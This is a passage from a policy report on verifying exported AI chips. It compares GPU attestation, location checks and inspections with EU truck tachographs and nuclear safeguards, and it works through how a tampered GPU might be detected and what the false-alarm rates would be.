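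Even a nearby reference server can't show which side of a border a GPU is on. A circle of 500 kilometres around Kuala Lumpur excludes China but includes Singapore and parts of Indonesia. Ruling out China would be harder in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border. The limit there would have to be under 2 milliseconds, and a GPU that is where it should be might fail because of a slow connection.

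Preparation time causes a bigger problem. Every millisecond of uncertainty about $p$ adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. To use invented figures, if a GPU took between 200 and 220 milliseconds to sign a report, the variation alone could add 2,000 kilometres. A better protocol would have the GPU return a short answer immediately and sign a record of the exchange afterwards, so that signing time wouldn't affect the measurement. This would probably require new firmware and perhaps new hardware, and NVIDIA hasn't announced such a feature.

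The verifier also has to apply its time limit to an answer that only the GPU could have produced. If it times only the agent, the operator could leave the server in Kuala Lumpur and forward the integrity check to a GPU in Shenzhen. The agent would answer quickly, and the GPU's signature would be valid. Even with the limit on the GPU's answer, somebody who had copied the GPU's key could answer from a laptop in Kuala Lumpur.

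A location check also can't show who is using a GPU. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued remote-access rules meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by renting chips in another country. Martin reports that the rules also require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

### What US law requires when somebody suspects tampering

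US export controls still apply to a GPU after it is sold. Robson (2025), in *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, warns that even a foreign company that only hosts other people's servers may be liable if it has restricted GPUs in its building. These rules mainly govern where chips go and who uses them, so tampering matters most when it hides a violation.

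The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would go further. It would require a company licensed to export an advanced chip to tell the Commerce Department promptly if it obtained credible information that someone had moved the chip, diverted it to another user or tampered with it. Tampering would include attempts to disable or spoof a location check.

A missed check-in probably wouldn't be credible information by itself, because it has many innocent causes. A signed report that kept failing, or an altered board that an inspector found, would be much stronger evidence. The duty to report would fall on the licensed exporter, which may be a server manufacturer with no access to Fleet Intelligence data. For the duty to work well, NVIDIA would have to pass its warnings to the exporter or report them itself.

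The Act's main requirement is a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a mechanism that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted a chip. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic inspections would also qualify. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the inspections don't have to be random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. This criticism is fair and also applies to scheduled electronic checks.

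The Act might not lead to signed reports from GPUs, given the range of options. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections, company attestations (statements by the company, not cryptographic reports) and location signals from the chip as possible methods. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA didn't respond to requests to confirm his account.

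In November 2026, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the Act. On 4 December, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* cited unnamed sources who said congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress had not yet released the final text or passed the bill, so it was uncertain whether exporters would have to report tampering.

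## The European truck tachograph, which reports its own tampering

European law already requires the tachographs in trucks and buses to report possible tampering by their owners. These devices record the vehicle's speed and distance and the driver's working hours. The European Union limits how long a driver may drive without rest, and hauliers can earn more by breaking those limits. Many tachograph owners therefore have a motive to falsify the records, as an operator might with an accelerator that a regulator monitors.

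Digital tachographs have been in use since 1 May 2006, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799* (2016), which contains the technical rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014* (2014) provides for a newer type, the smart tachograph, which uses satellite positioning and can send data to roadside inspectors while the truck is moving. Its main unit contains a clock, a memory and slots for the cards that identify drivers. A separate motion sensor at the gearbox sends the unit the truck's speed.

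### Events that the recorder logs

The European Union divides abnormal readings into "events", which may result from attempted fraud, and "faults", which may result from broken equipment. *Detection of events and/or faults*, part of the technical rules, lists 15 kinds of event. The table shows the events most similar to the signals from an accelerator and its server, with their triggers from the 2018 version of the rules.

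| Event | Trigger | Similar signal from an accelerator or server |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply interruption | The unit or motion sensor loses power for more than 200 milliseconds | A gap in the TPM's clock |
| Security breach attempt | Anything else that affects the security of the unit, the sensor or an external satellite receiver | An alarm from a glitch detector |
| Time conflict | The unit's clock and satellite time differ by more than a minute | A jump in a signed counter |
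| Time overlap | A driver's card shows a last withdrawal later than the unit's current time | A restart count that has gone down |
| Motion data error | The sensor's data stop, or fail an integrity or authentication check | Missing telemetry or an invalid signature |
| Vehicle motion conflict | The motion sensor and the satellite receiver disagree about the truck's movement | A GPU's power reading that contradicts an external meter |
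| Absence of position information | The unit gets no position for more than three hours of driving | A missed check-in |

A time overlap reveals something close to state rollback. If somebody sets the unit's clock back a day, the next driver's card may already hold a time later than the clock's, recorded in the same truck or a different one. To hide this, the owner would also have to falsify the cards, which drivers take with them.

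The limit for a time conflict is loose enough that ordinary clock drift doesn't trigger one. A clock that runs 20 ppm fast takes about 35 days to gain a minute, and the unit corrects its clock at regular intervals. The unit doesn't log a time conflict if it has had no valid satellite signal for 30 days, presumably because normal drift could then explain the difference.

The European Commission also requires a record of the latest clock adjustment and the five largest, including the old and new times and the workshop responsible. A TPM's quote doesn't include this history, so the TPM's owner can move the clock forward to hide an outage. An EU amendment distinguishes automatic corrections after possible tampering from those made for maintenance. Accelerator verifiers would benefit from the same distinction.

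Some tachographs have an external satellite receiver in its own tamper-detecting case. If somebody breaches the case, the receiver must erase its memory, including its cryptographic keys. The European Commission allows the receiver either to return a tamper code or to stop answering. If it stops answering, the main unit logs a communication error after 20 minutes of driving. The tachograph therefore has its own record of the lost communication, whereas if a chip with Caliptra loses its keys, a remote verifier has to detect that the chip's report is missing.

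### Comparing speed from two sources

One well-known fraud uses a magnet to stop the motion sensor from registering movement, so the tachograph records a rest while the truck is driving. The satellite receiver provides a second measurement of speed that the magnet doesn't affect.

In the original 2016 rules, the unit compares the two speeds at least every ten seconds. Over five minutes of movement this gives at least 30 differences. The unit discards the largest 20% and averages the rest:

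$$\bar d = \frac{1}{24}\sum_{i=1}^{24} |v_{\text{satellite},i} - v_{\text{sensor},i}|$$

where the sum covers the 24 smallest of 30 differences. (The rules call this a median, but it is a trimmed mean.) If $\bar d$ stays above 10 km/h for five uninterrupted minutes, the unit logs a motion conflict. Discarding the largest differences means that a minute of bad satellite readings in every five won't cause a false alarm.

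If a truck travels at 85 km/h while its sensor reports a standstill, the difference easily exceeds the limit. If the sensor reported 76 km/h instead, the difference would be only 9 km/h and the unit would log nothing. But the haulier would gain little. The false speed would hide only 11% of the distance and no working time, because the tachograph would still record that the driver was driving.

Small discrepancies matter more with accelerators than with trucks because hidden computation adds up across a cluster. A regulator using the tachograph's method would therefore need much tighter limits, or a check on the total discrepancy over weeks.

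The comparison also needs a satellite signal. If the signal disappears, the unit can't log a motion conflict, and under the 2018 rules it logs the missing position only after more than three hours of driving. A haulier who blocked the signal for less time could avoid both events. The Commission replaced the rules for time and motion conflicts in 2021, so newer tachographs may behave differently. Newer tachographs must also use a Galileo service that authenticates satellite messages, which makes it harder to fake a position.

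### Reading the flags from a moving truck

An inspector can check whether a truck's tachograph has logged anything suspicious without stopping the truck. The inspector's equipment sends a request by short-range radio, and the tachograph sends back the data. The European Union requires the link to authenticate both devices and protect the data from alteration.

The answer contains a short list of items, including:

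- the latest security breach attempt and the longest power interruption
- sensor faults, motion data errors and motion conflicts
- clock adjustments and the dates of the last two calibrations
- the truck's registration number and the speed the tachograph is recording

The last two items are useful because the inspector can check them from the roadside. If a truck passes at 80 km/h and its tachograph reports zero, the inspector knows something is wrong without further comparison.

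Sending only the longest power interruption keeps the message short but could hide a pattern. If a truck's battery was disconnected for a day last winter, its tachograph would report only that interruption, even if it had since lost power for ten minutes every night. The inspector would have to stop the truck and read the stored records to look for the shorter interruptions.

Inspectors can use a remote reading only to help decide which trucks to stop. The law does not allow the reading to lead to an automatic fine or penalty. Inspectors must delete the data within three hours unless the data indicate possible manipulation. If the roadside check doesn't confirm the manipulation, they must delete those data too.

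An example with invented rates shows why this is sensible. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 trucks have a manipulated tachograph, and that 60% of those trucks send a warning, as do 5% of trucks without one. Inspectors would receive 12 warnings from trucks with manipulated tachographs and 49 from the rest. Fining the owner of every truck that sent a warning would punish about four innocent hauliers for each guilty one. But if inspectors stopped those 61 trucks, they would find 12 manipulated tachographs, whereas stopping 61 trucks at random would typically find one.

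The other eight manipulated trucks would pass without a warning. The law therefore lets inspectors continue random checks whatever the remote readings show. A regulator of accelerators would also need random checks, because an attacker who can suppress every flag still cannot choose which machine an inspector opens.

The three-hour limit would be harder to copy. Many signs of tampering with accelerators, such as repeated short absences or a falling lifetime error count, appear only over months. A tachograph keeps its long record in the truck, with room for a year of driver activity. An accelerator could likewise send only a few flags and keep a detailed log for inspectors to read on site. This would reveal less about the operator's business, but the log would have to be in memory that the operator couldn't restore to an earlier copy.

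### Italian fines for a lost satellite signal

The ban on automatic penalties hasn't prevented disputes over what a flag means. Trans.info's *Drivers receive high fines for 'lack of GNSS signal'* reports that Italian authorities have fined hauliers when a smart tachograph recorded a missing satellite signal. They used a law against manipulated or broken tachographs. Its penalties are a fine of €866 to €3,464, ten penalty points and a possible suspension of the driver's licence for up to three months.

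Italy's interior ministry had already said in February 2024 that two of the error codes involved don't indicate a broken device. They can come from a software problem or a temporary failure to authenticate the satellite signal. Outside interference can also make a truck lose the signal. Trans.info cites a May 2025 Council of the European Union document describing a growing number of such disruptions, mainly from Russia and Belarus.

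Trans.info, which reports for the transport industry, doesn't give the number of fines or lost signals, so its account can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate. It correctly tells hauliers that EU rules treat a missing signal as an anomaly and not a failure. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the rules list a missing position as an event, the category for possible fraud.

Officers seem to have issued the fines because they saw a code during a check and treated it as proof. In Italy, a workshop's finding that the tachograph works properly can support an appeal, but only after the driver has been fined. Accelerator operators could have the same problem with a code such as NVIDIA's unlabelled index 9. A regulator would need to publish what each code means and which test confirms it before inspectors use them.

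### Maintenance and seals

Honest repairs would set off many of these events, so the unit doesn't log most of them in calibration mode. The European Commission restricts this mode to people with a workshop card, which national authorities issue to approved workshops and manufacturers. A dishonest workshop, or someone with a stolen card, could therefore tamper with a tachograph without triggering a power interruption, motion conflict or security breach event.

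To protect against this, the tachograph records its maintenance. The unit stores its 20 most recent calibrations, with the workshop's name, the card number, the old and new clock and odometer values, and the identifiers of the seals. The motion sensor separately records the first and latest units it was paired with. To hide a replacement sensor, a fraudster would have to make the records in both devices agree.

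Accelerators need something similar. If a technician clears a GPU's lifetime error count, for example, the GPU should record when this happened and who authorized it.

Physical seals can reveal tampering that the electronics might miss. Approved workshops seal the tachograph's components and vulnerable connections, including the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox. A mechanic may break a seal to repair the truck but must leave a written statement on board with the date, time and reason. An approved workshop must then check and calibrate the tachograph and replace the seal within seven days. Workshops must also inspect every tachograph at least once every two years and look for manipulation devices.

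An inspector who breaks a seal must keep a control card in the tachograph until the inspection is finished, and record the numbers of the old seal and any new one. This protects the haulier from blame for the inspector's work. Similar records would be useful in a data centre, where opening a server for an inspection could cause the same outage and missing reports as tampering.

### Gaps in nuclear monitoring

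Ansari's model for tamper evidence in AI chips is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors states, and states can be much more capable than hauliers. The agency leaves cameras, seals and radiation monitors in nuclear facilities between inspections. When a camera stops or a monitor's data conflict with the operator's records, inspectors usually look for a cause rather than take this as proof that somebody has diverted material. If they can no longer be sure the material stayed in place, they can count or measure it again. This remedy works much less well for computation. After a ten-hour gap, an inspector can confirm that a GPU is present and running approved firmware, but has no stock of past calculations to measure. A regulator may therefore need to treat gaps in an accelerator's record more strictly than nuclear inspectors treat a failed camera.

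### Differences between a truck and a data centre

Police can stop a truck a few minutes after reading its flags, before the driver has much chance to remove a device or repair a seal. An inspector who receives a warning from a data centre may need days to get there, and longer if it is in another country. In that time, the operator could restore the firmware or replace a board. Keeping an inspector permanently at a large site would reduce the delay but cost much more than a roadside check.

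The tachograph also gets the time and the truck's speed from satellites, which no haulier controls. Accelerators have no equivalent source that measures their computation. A sealed electricity meter is the closest, but the regulator has to provide it.

Most tachograph fraudsters also lack a laboratory that could extract keys from a chip, and the EU's security tests reflect this. Manufacturers have to look for vulnerabilities at least every two years, and a certification body tests whether "individuals in possession of publicly available knowledge" could exploit the known ones. If it finds a vulnerability in a model already on sale, the authorities must make sure it gets fixed, and can withdraw the model's approval. A state that wanted to tamper with its own accelerators could do far more than the attackers considered in these tests.

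Some server chips, such as AMD's Milan processors, would probably fail even this modest standard, because the code for Shen and Qin's attack is public. Under rules like those for tachographs, the authorities could withdraw approval from the whole Milan generation.

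## One chip's absence followed through every signal

Tampering with an accelerator would usually disturb several signals, and an operator would have to explain all of them together. The hypothetical case below follows one tampered GPU through every signal.

An operator runs 100,000 GPUs in servers of eight. One night a technician removes a GPU and sends it to a laboratory. It returns 21 days later with its original key inside. It now runs code the manufacturer never approved, but it still signs the measurements of the approved firmware.

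The verifier has better data than NVIDIA's current attestation claims provide. Every day it sends each GPU a nonce and gets back a signed report with the firmware version, debug state, lifetime error counts and a free-running counter value. It also receives quotes from each server's TPM and readings from a sealed electricity meter on each server. All other telemetry passes through the operator's software.

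### Before, during and after

Months of ordinary reports give the verifier a baseline for this GPU, including its error counts and clock skew, but they contain no sign that the GPU will be removed.

On the night itself, the technician switches the server off for half an hour. The TPM's reset count rises by one, and its clock falls 30 minutes behind the verifier's. All eight GPUs stop reporting but only seven resume, which is probably the strongest evidence in the case.

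| Signal | While the GPU is away | After it returns | How the operator could weaken the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed reports | None for 21 days | Valid, with the expected measurements | Copy the key and answer from another machine |
| Server restarts | One, at the removal | One more, at the return | Announce maintenance for both nights |
| Firmware version | No reading | The expected version | Update the GPU before its first report |
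| Debug state | No reading, even if the port is open | Locked | Lock the port before the return |
| Lifetime error counts | No reading | At or above the old values | Leave the stored counts alone |
| Clock | No reading | Counter restarts from zero; skew unchanged | Keep the original board and server |
| Power | Server draws about 600 W less | Normal, unless the GPU does undeclared work | Put an unregistered GPU in the slot |

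A verifier that checked only the returned GPU would probably accept it. Whoever controls the GPU's firmware can make it sign the expected values, and the clock skew should match because the oscillator is the same. Most of the evidence comes from the period when the GPU was missing. Over 21 days, a server without one 600 W GPU would use about 302 kWh less electricity.

The firmware version can still expose a careless operator. Suppose the fleet moved to new firmware on day ten, when the operator says the GPU was on a shelf. The GPU should come back with the old version. If its first report lists the new one, somebody switched it on while it was away.

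The gap in the reports might also be much shorter than the chip's absence. If the laboratory copied the key on day five, a computer could sign the daily reports from then on. The operator would still have to invent telemetry for the GPU, and it wouldn't match the meter readings unless something else in the server used the missing 600 W.

### The operator declares the chip faulty

GPUs fail often enough to make this excuse believable. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a physical replacement rate of about 0.45% a year for the A100s and H100s at Delta, the Illinois supercomputer. In a fleet of 100,000, that would be about 450 replacements a year, or 26 every 21 days.

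But a GPU that somebody has replaced shouldn't come back. One that returns with the same identifier and key needs proof of a repair:

- a record of the fault, dated before the removal
- the courier's records of both journeys, with the serial number
- the manufacturer's record of what it received, changed and sent back

The operator can write its own fault log and repair ticket, so the manufacturer's record is the most valuable. The records should also cover the GPU's whole absence. If the courier and the manufacturer account for only nine of the 21 days, the verifier should ask where the GPU was for the other 12.

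The signed data should match the paperwork. If the ticket lists uncorrectable memory errors as the cause, the GPU's last reports before removal should include them, and the GPU should return with spare rows in use or new memory. If the listed cause is that the GPU fell off the bus, the whole server should normally have restarted shortly before the removal.

An operator could get around most of these checks by sending a genuinely faulty GPU for repair and diverting it to the laboratory on the way back. Only the dates and a physical inspection would then be likely to reveal the detour.

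### The whole rack goes down

If the operator blames a rack failure, the other GPUs in the rack must have failed in the same way. Suppose the rack holds 32 GPUs in four servers. After a power failure, the TPM clocks in all four servers should have the same gap, and the meters should read zero for the same period. A network failure would leave the servers running, so their TPM clocks should have no gap and each GPU's counter should have advanced by 21 days. But the removed GPU's counter would have restarted from zero.

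The length of the outage is a bigger problem for the operator. Cui and colleagues list eight system-wide outages at Delta in 855 days, none of which resulted from a GPU error. A tornado that disturbed the power caused one, file system failures caused two, the network caused three and maintenance caused two. They also describe a GPU error that kept one server out of service for 23 hours. An outage of about a day would explain one missing report out of 21. If 31 GPUs returned on the second day, the operator would need another explanation for the one still missing.

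The operator could keep the whole rack off for three weeks. At $2 per GPU-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use for an H100, this would cost about $32,000 in lost computing time, which a state or a large company could easily afford. The outage would also hide which of the 32 GPUs had been in the laboratory, so the verifier would have to suspect all of them. But an outage that long should produce invoices and repair visits, and it is unusual enough to justify an inspection.

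### The chip never returns

If an operator says that a GPU burned out and was scrapped, or that somebody stole it, the verifier has nothing to test. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody in which the latest recorded holder is responsible if somebody diverts a chip. This is a good rule for missing chips, because the verifier wouldn't have to prove tampering to hold the operator responsible.

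A disposal certificate is weak evidence unless the verifier trusts whoever issued it. The remains of a GPU aren't much better, because a broken GPU can't sign a nonce, so the verifier can check only its markings. Avellar and Grunewald warn about swapped serial numbers and replicas. They describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly helped smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors say the scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers in place of equipment already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

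The verifier should stop accepting the missing GPU's key, in case somebody has copied it. This protects the fleet from false reports signed with that key, but the laboratory might still use the missing GPU to learn about the other 99,999. An operator that replaces 450 GPUs a year and could write them off without proof would have more than one a day for experiments.

### How often a flag is right

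Suppose a signal flags 90% of tampered GPUs and wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy ones each month. With one tampered GPU in 100,000, the verifier should expect about 100 false alarms, so the probability that a flag is right is

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 100} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Designers of intrusion detection systems, which look for attacks on computer networks, have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), reproduce a later version of the argument, in which a system handles 100,000 events a day and two of them are intrusions. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, and Axelsson expected staff to stop caring about the alarms.

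Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), most detectors that look for unusual behaviour have rates of around 1%, and only rare exceptions reach 0.1%. At 1%, fewer than one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

The verifier can do much better by waiting for two signals to agree, such as a long silence and a fall in the lifetime error count. Let $d$ be the share of tampered GPUs that each signal catches, $f$ its false-alarm rate and $N$ the number of healthy GPUs. Let $c$ be the probability that a GPU wrongly flagged for silence is also wrongly flagged for its error count. With one tampered GPU,

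$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{both flags}) = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + N f c}.$$

If the two signals are independent, $c$ is the same as $f$. The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Flags required | Tampered GPU caught | False alarms a month | Probability that the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 81% | 0.1 | 89% |
| Two, with $c$ = 1% | 81% | 1 | 45% |
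| Two, with $c$ = 20% | 81% | 20 | 4% |

For an alarm to be more likely right than wrong, $c$ has to be below about 0.8%.

The 89% also assumes that there is one GPU to catch every month. If somebody tampered with only one GPU a year and the signals could catch it only in the month it happened, the verifier would expect 0.81 true alarms and 1.2 false ones over the year, so about 40% of alarms would be true.

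### Outages and updates

The 20 shared false alarms in the last row could come from three servers. If those servers lost power during the month, 24 healthy GPUs would go silent and restart together. A verifier that treated silence and restarts as independent evidence would wrongly find all 24 strongly suspect.

Firmware updates can disturb even more signals. An update changes the version, restarts the GPU and may give it a new attestation key, and a failed update can stop it from sending reports. Anyone who counted these as four separate warnings would be almost certain that a GPU had been tampered with when its update had simply failed.

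Honest repairs are the hardest shared cause to rule out because repairers and attackers both switch the GPU off for days, and both may open its debug port or replace parts of its board. More readings from the GPU do little to distinguish the two, which is why the manufacturer's repair record is so valuable.

A verifier can reduce the problem by treating an outage as one event, however many GPUs it affects, and then looking for GPUs that behaved differently from their neighbours. An operator could remove a GPU during a real outage, so the verifier shouldn't ignore flags raised during one. It should check that every GPU came back afterwards.

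Attackers can also link signals. The 81% figure holds only if evading one signal makes an attacker no more likely to evade the other. That isn't true of the version and the error counts, because both depend on the GPU's firmware. A signed report and a sealed meter are a better pair.

### Inspecting the flagged chips

An inspection provides a check that outages and updates don't affect, because a failed switch doesn't leave solder on a circuit board. Suppose an inspector recognizes 80% of tampered GPUs and wrongly condemns one healthy GPU in 1,000. If the inspector examines every GPU that a single signal flags, the probability that a condemned GPU is really tampered with is

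$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.8}{0.9 \times 0.8 + 100 \times 0.001} = \frac{0.72}{0.82} \approx 88\%.$$

This is nearly as good as two independent signals and requires about 1,200 inspections a year. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for monitoring large training runs, Shavit (2023) estimates that one inspector could check at least 1,000 chips a year, especially at a central site. At that rate, one or two inspectors would be enough.

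If $c$ is 20% and the verifier waits for two signals, it needs only 21 inspections a month but finds the tampered GPU 65% of the time instead of 72%. When inspections are this cheap, it makes more sense to inspect after one signal and use a second to decide which GPUs to inspect first.

Shavit would have the inspector confirm the serial number, read the chip's logs and look for physical tampering with its security features. This GPU would pass the serial number check and could sign a fresh nonce in front of the inspector, so only the physical examination would be likely to help. Shavit argues that most hardware attacks damage a chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. That is plausible for attacks that open the package, but less convincing for voltage glitching, which may leave only a few solder marks that a laboratory has three weeks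 to clean up. If inspectors recognized only 30% of tampered GPUs, they would still be right about 73% of the time when they condemned one, but they would pass most tampered GPUs.

Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to ambiguous evidence, such as a flag, in stages. The verifier would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, perhaps with more random sampling in the suspicious area. After that it could use more intrusive methods or, in extreme cases, demand that the operator turn clusters off. For the missing GPU, the verifier would ask for the repair papers, then examine the GPU and its neighbours. Inspectors should use the flag to decide where to look, not to judge whether the operator is guilty. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, so that an operator can't carry out a large violation as a series of small, ambiguous ones.

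### Finding a chip that raises no flags

A well-prepared operator might trigger no flags. The attack on AMD's Milan processors took less than five hours, including preparation, so an equally fast attack on a GPU could fit between two daily reports. The operator could then use the copied key to answer for the original GPU, put an unregistered GPU in its slot and keep the original in the laboratory for three weeks. The verifier would see only a few server restarts.

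Random inspections can still find such a GPU, because they don't depend on its record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) proposes that inspectors choose chips by their identifiers, at short notice and at random times. It also suggests video surveillance in data centres, storage and transit, which might record the removal. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. A GPU that had been taken apart in a laboratory would probably miss that deadline, and the unregistered GPU would have the wrong serial number unless somebody had forged it.

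If the verifier inspects $n$ of $N$ GPUs at random each month and recognizes a share $q$ of tampered ones, the probability of finding at least one of $k$ tampered GPUs is approximately

$$P(\text{found}) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{qn}{N}\right)^k.$$

With 1,000 random inspections a month and $q$ at 80%, the verifier would have a 0.8% chance of finding a single tampered GPU in any month, and about a 9% chance over a year. If the operator had tampered with 300 GPUs, the chance of finding at least one would be 91% in the first month. Random inspection is therefore a good way to stop an operator from tampering with hundreds of GPUs, though it would probably miss a single one. Shavit's proposal relies on the same effect, since inspectors need to find only one chip from each large training run. At Shavit's rate, 1,000 inspections a month would take about 12 inspectors.

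Random inspections also measure how well the signals work. Suppose 12,000 random inspections in a year found three tampered GPUs that no signal had flagged. With $q$ at 80%, this would suggest about 31 such GPUs in the whole fleet, and the verifier would know that its signals were catching far fewer than 90% of tampered GPUs. A verifier that inspected only flagged GPUs would never discover the ones its signals missed, and operators would soon learn that GPUs with clean records were not inspected.

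For a single GPU that raises no flags, people may be a better source of evidence than inspections. Somebody has to remove the GPU, carry it to the laboratory and attack it, and few people have the skills for the attack. One academic whom Baker and colleagues interviewed estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students. A verifier might therefore be able to offer most of the leading specialists a safe way to report such work.
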